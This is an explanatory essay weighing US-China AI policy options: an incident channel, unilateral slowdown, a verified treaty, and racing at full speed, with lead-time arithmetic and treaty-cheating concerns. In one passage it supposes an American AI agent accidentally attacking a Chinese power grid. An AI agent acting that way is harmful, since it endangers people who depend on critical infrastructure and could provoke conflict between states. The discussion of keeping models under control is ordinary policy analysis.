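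The American rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips took effect on the day of the meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip curbs could test the détente. Washington may see the rule as a precaution compatible with talks, while Beijing may see it as better evidence of American intentions than anything said in Shenzhen.

An incident channel could still be valuable. If an American AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But Beijing would have to believe the explanation, and the channel alone gives neither side a way to check the other's claims.

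### Slowing down alone

The best argument for an American slowdown is that the United States is ahead and could use part of its lead to work on safety. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn much more from today's models than from those of 2023.

The main weakness is that the lead is short. Suppose it is eight months, as CAISI estimated in May 2026, and that American developers halve their speed while Chinese developers continue as before. China catches up after 16 months. The Americans make eight months' worth of progress in that time, so slowing down gives them eight extra months for safety work. If export controls also cut Chinese progress by a quarter, China takes 32 months to catch up and the gain doubles to 16 months. Chinese developers might slow down somewhat anyway, since they learn from American models.

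Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than any American lead could provide.

The United States could slow down without inspections in China, but the US government would need good estimates of how capable China's unreleased models are. Evaluators inside each American company could check that it was obeying the limits.

China could slow down alone without giving up a lead, but it would fall further behind, and the leading American companies would still be competing with one another. Chinese restraint could matter more to American politicians, who would find it harder to cite China as a reason to hurry.

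### A verified agreement

A verified agreement could allow a slowdown lasting years, because neither country would have to fear that the other was using the time to get ahead. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under this plan, if Beijing insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

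The main problem with a treaty is cheating, which is why Aschenbrenner dismissed the idea. Inspectors would have to count advanced chips, visit large data centers, and check what the chips were doing without learning commercial or military secrets. Unlike chips and power lines, better algorithms are not hard to hide.

A small secret project could be surprisingly useful. If a developer needs four times the research compute to double its pace, as Gan's model assumes, a hidden site with 4 percent of a country's chips would advance about a fifth as fast as all of them together. Smuggling makes such projects harder to rule out, because inspectors can't easily count chips that entered a country illegally. Trump's opposition to global rules makes an agreement to slow down unlikely while he is president.

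### Continuing at full speed

One advantage of continuing at full speed is that the United States wouldn't have to rely on China's good faith. If a small lead could become decisive and China would break any promise, the United States might lose its security by slowing down. Faster progress would also bring medical and economic benefits sooner.

But a policy of developing AI at full speed assumes that China is certain to make an all-out effort, and it makes that effort more likely. It also leaves developers less time to learn how to control their models.

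Washington could continue at full speed without inspecting anything in China. It would still need to know that American developers can control what they build, but the accord lets the companies choose their auditors and decide what to publish.
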